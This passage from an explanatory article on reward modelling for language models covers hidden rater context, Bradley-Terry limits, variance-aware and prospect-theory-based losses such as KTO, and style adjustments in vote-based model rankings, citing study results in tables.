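The ranking also doesn't reflect how much people care. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, who badly need the information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20. The average gain is 3.2, but the reward model gives answers that mention the grant a lower score because most users prefer answers without it.

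Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also prove that the simple model, Bradley-Terry, generally gets the order right when hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each answer.

Researchers who apply voting theory to RLHF have found further problems. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, presents a proof that when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, a Bradley-Terry model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. Rawat also describes a 2025 result that fitting one such model to people with different preferences unavoidably reduces welfare.

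Siththaranjan and colleagues' richer model gives each answer a spread of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave it pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour:

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
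|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories of score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories of score, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions judge an answer by the 1st percentile of its spread of scores. Without this rule, both richer models gave harmful answers the higher score more often than Bradley-Terry did, and they were no better at predicting which answers raters found helpful. The benefit came from using the spread cautiously, which a model that gives each answer a single score can't do. The test measured only reward models, so the effect on a trained chatbot is an inference.

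Later work confirms that treating disagreement as noise can discard real preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements were at least partly due to causes such as an unclear prompt or different preferences about detail. For example, raters disagreed over a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift.

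Bradley-Terry models trained on these data favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed. A model that used a spread of scores distinguished these cases better, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is an improvement in predicting ratings, specifically where raters will disagree.

A spread is hard to estimate from comparisons, though. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all predicted picks unchanged. This is the old confound between β and the size of the rewards. They also cite Frick (2025), who found that models that estimate a spread performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, despite their extra flexibility.

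Their remedy is to record whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. Suppose the standards are −1 and 1, and an answer exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If its quality ratings follow a bell curve, only an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 fit both figures. With these labels, the richer model beat the alternatives on four datasets of real disagreements, and language models trained with it improved too. But the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so some of the gain may come from information about good answers already in those models.

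A developer can also give each user a separate reward function, but how well this works depends heavily on the design. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compares two earlier methods that represent each user as a list of numbers. With 20 responses from a user, one method scored 80% and the other 61%. The better method had stopped improving after 10 responses.

### A loss modelled on prospect theory

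*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) built a human bias into the training objective. It started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO requires only a label of good or bad for each answer. Its objective includes loss aversion, a diminishing response to larger gains and losses, and a reference point that separates gains from losses, all taken from prospect theory.

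In KTO, an answer's reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began. The reference point is roughly the average reward across the model's answers. Training then maximises these values:

value of a good answer = weight on gains ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reward − reference point)))

value of a bad answer = weight on losses ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reference point − reward)))

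Here β sets how quickly the value levels off, not how reliable a rater is. Ethayarajh and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and tested the trained models on mathematics (GSM8K) and reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Training method | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, equal weights on gains and losses | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
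| KTO without levelling off | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO with losses counting double | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO with gains counting double | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The default version gives gains and losses equal weight, so it leaves out loss aversion, the best-known bias in the theory. In the original experiments with money, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The setting closest to 2.25 did worse than the default on both tests, and much worse on reasoning. The shape of the loss function clearly matters, but bringing it closer to human loss aversion did not help.

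In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's answers to a reference answer 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1%. But KTO scored lower than DPO on the question-answering test TydiQA (31.2 against 36.5).

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest an explanation that has little to do with psychology. Because the value levels off, an answer that the language model scores very differently from its label has almost no effect on KTO training. This protects training from mislabelled ratings, but it can also prevent the model from learning from difficult, correctly labelled examples. They expect DPO to do better when ratings are clean and consistent. They also say that people almost certainly value money differently from the way they judge text.

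These gains are all in the trained model's behaviour. KTO aims for answers that a person with the assumed attitudes would value most. It doesn't correct ratings for loss aversion or test whether raters have it. Researchers still use KTO, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026) describes KTO as matching or exceeding methods like DPO.

### Adding evidence instead of parameters

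In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) compared Bradley-Terry with a model that also learns how strongly raters prefer an answer. Their model ranks comparisons by some sign of preference strength and fits larger score gaps to those with stronger preferences. With only one comparison to rank, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. They trained both models on a dataset with four ratings for each pair of answers, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

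Response times, which can reveal preferences in the laboratory, performed poorly. Raters also had to fill in categories and write reasons, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took. Raters' statements of whether a preference was clear or slight added 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.41). Agreement among the four raters added 3 points.

In one control, a version trained on random preference strengths beat the main Bradley-Terry model at predicting new ratings from the same dataset, but not on the outside benchmark. The Bradley-Terry model had begun to overfit, and even a meaningless ranking task reduced the overfitting. A developer who tested only on ratings from the same dataset could have concluded that the random numbers measured how strongly people felt.

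Agreement among raters is informative, but given what Zhang and colleagues found, it partly measures how widely people share a taste. The 3-point gain is therefore an improvement in benchmark scores and does not show that raters in the minority were careless.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that predicting raters' numerical scores directly, with no model of choice, worked much better than Bradley-Terry across many language models, although the gap was smaller for stronger ones. This fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that such a regression recovers average benefit when context is hidden. However, scores contain more information than picks, and the dataset of picks left out pairs that raters couldn't tell apart, so the two methods differed in their data as well as their formula.

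### Whether longer answers are better

One bias term is already in wide use. Arena.ai ranks language models by letting people vote between two answers, and *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same method for its own votes. People tend to vote for longer answers with more formatting, so both add a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(quality gap + style weights × differences in style)))

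Arena.ai has adjusted its default rankings for style since May 2025. On *RSI Arena*'s scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes when the two answers have the same style. If one model always writes longer answers than another and wins 64% of the votes, it may be 100 points better, or the two may be equally good and voters may prefer longer answers.

Votes on other pairs help to estimate the effect of length, but they can't show whether that effect is a bias. A longer answer may win because it explains more, or because some people like detail. A single weight on length treats both as the same distortion, and in the first case the style term removes real quality from the model's rating. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues classified in their two datasets, and individuals often differed in how much detail they wanted.

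This kind of absorption is hard to detect because developers seldom have an independent record of what raters value. Kaufmann and colleagues note that real datasets generally lack the true rewards, so they could measure only in simulations how well their model recovered strengths of preference. Developers usually test a reward model on more ratings, which contain the same biases as its training ratings. If people mistakenly vote for longer answers, a reward model that also favors length will predict new votes better, and a chatbot trained on it will win more of those votes.

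Benchmarks with correct answers avoid this problem, but only by using what is true as the standard instead of what raters want. The dataset of helpful and harmless answers is a partial exception because it records which instruction each rater followed. This let Siththaranjan and colleagues confirm that their model had detected a real conflict between two goals. However, the dataset doesn't record how much weight the raters themselves would have given to each goal.
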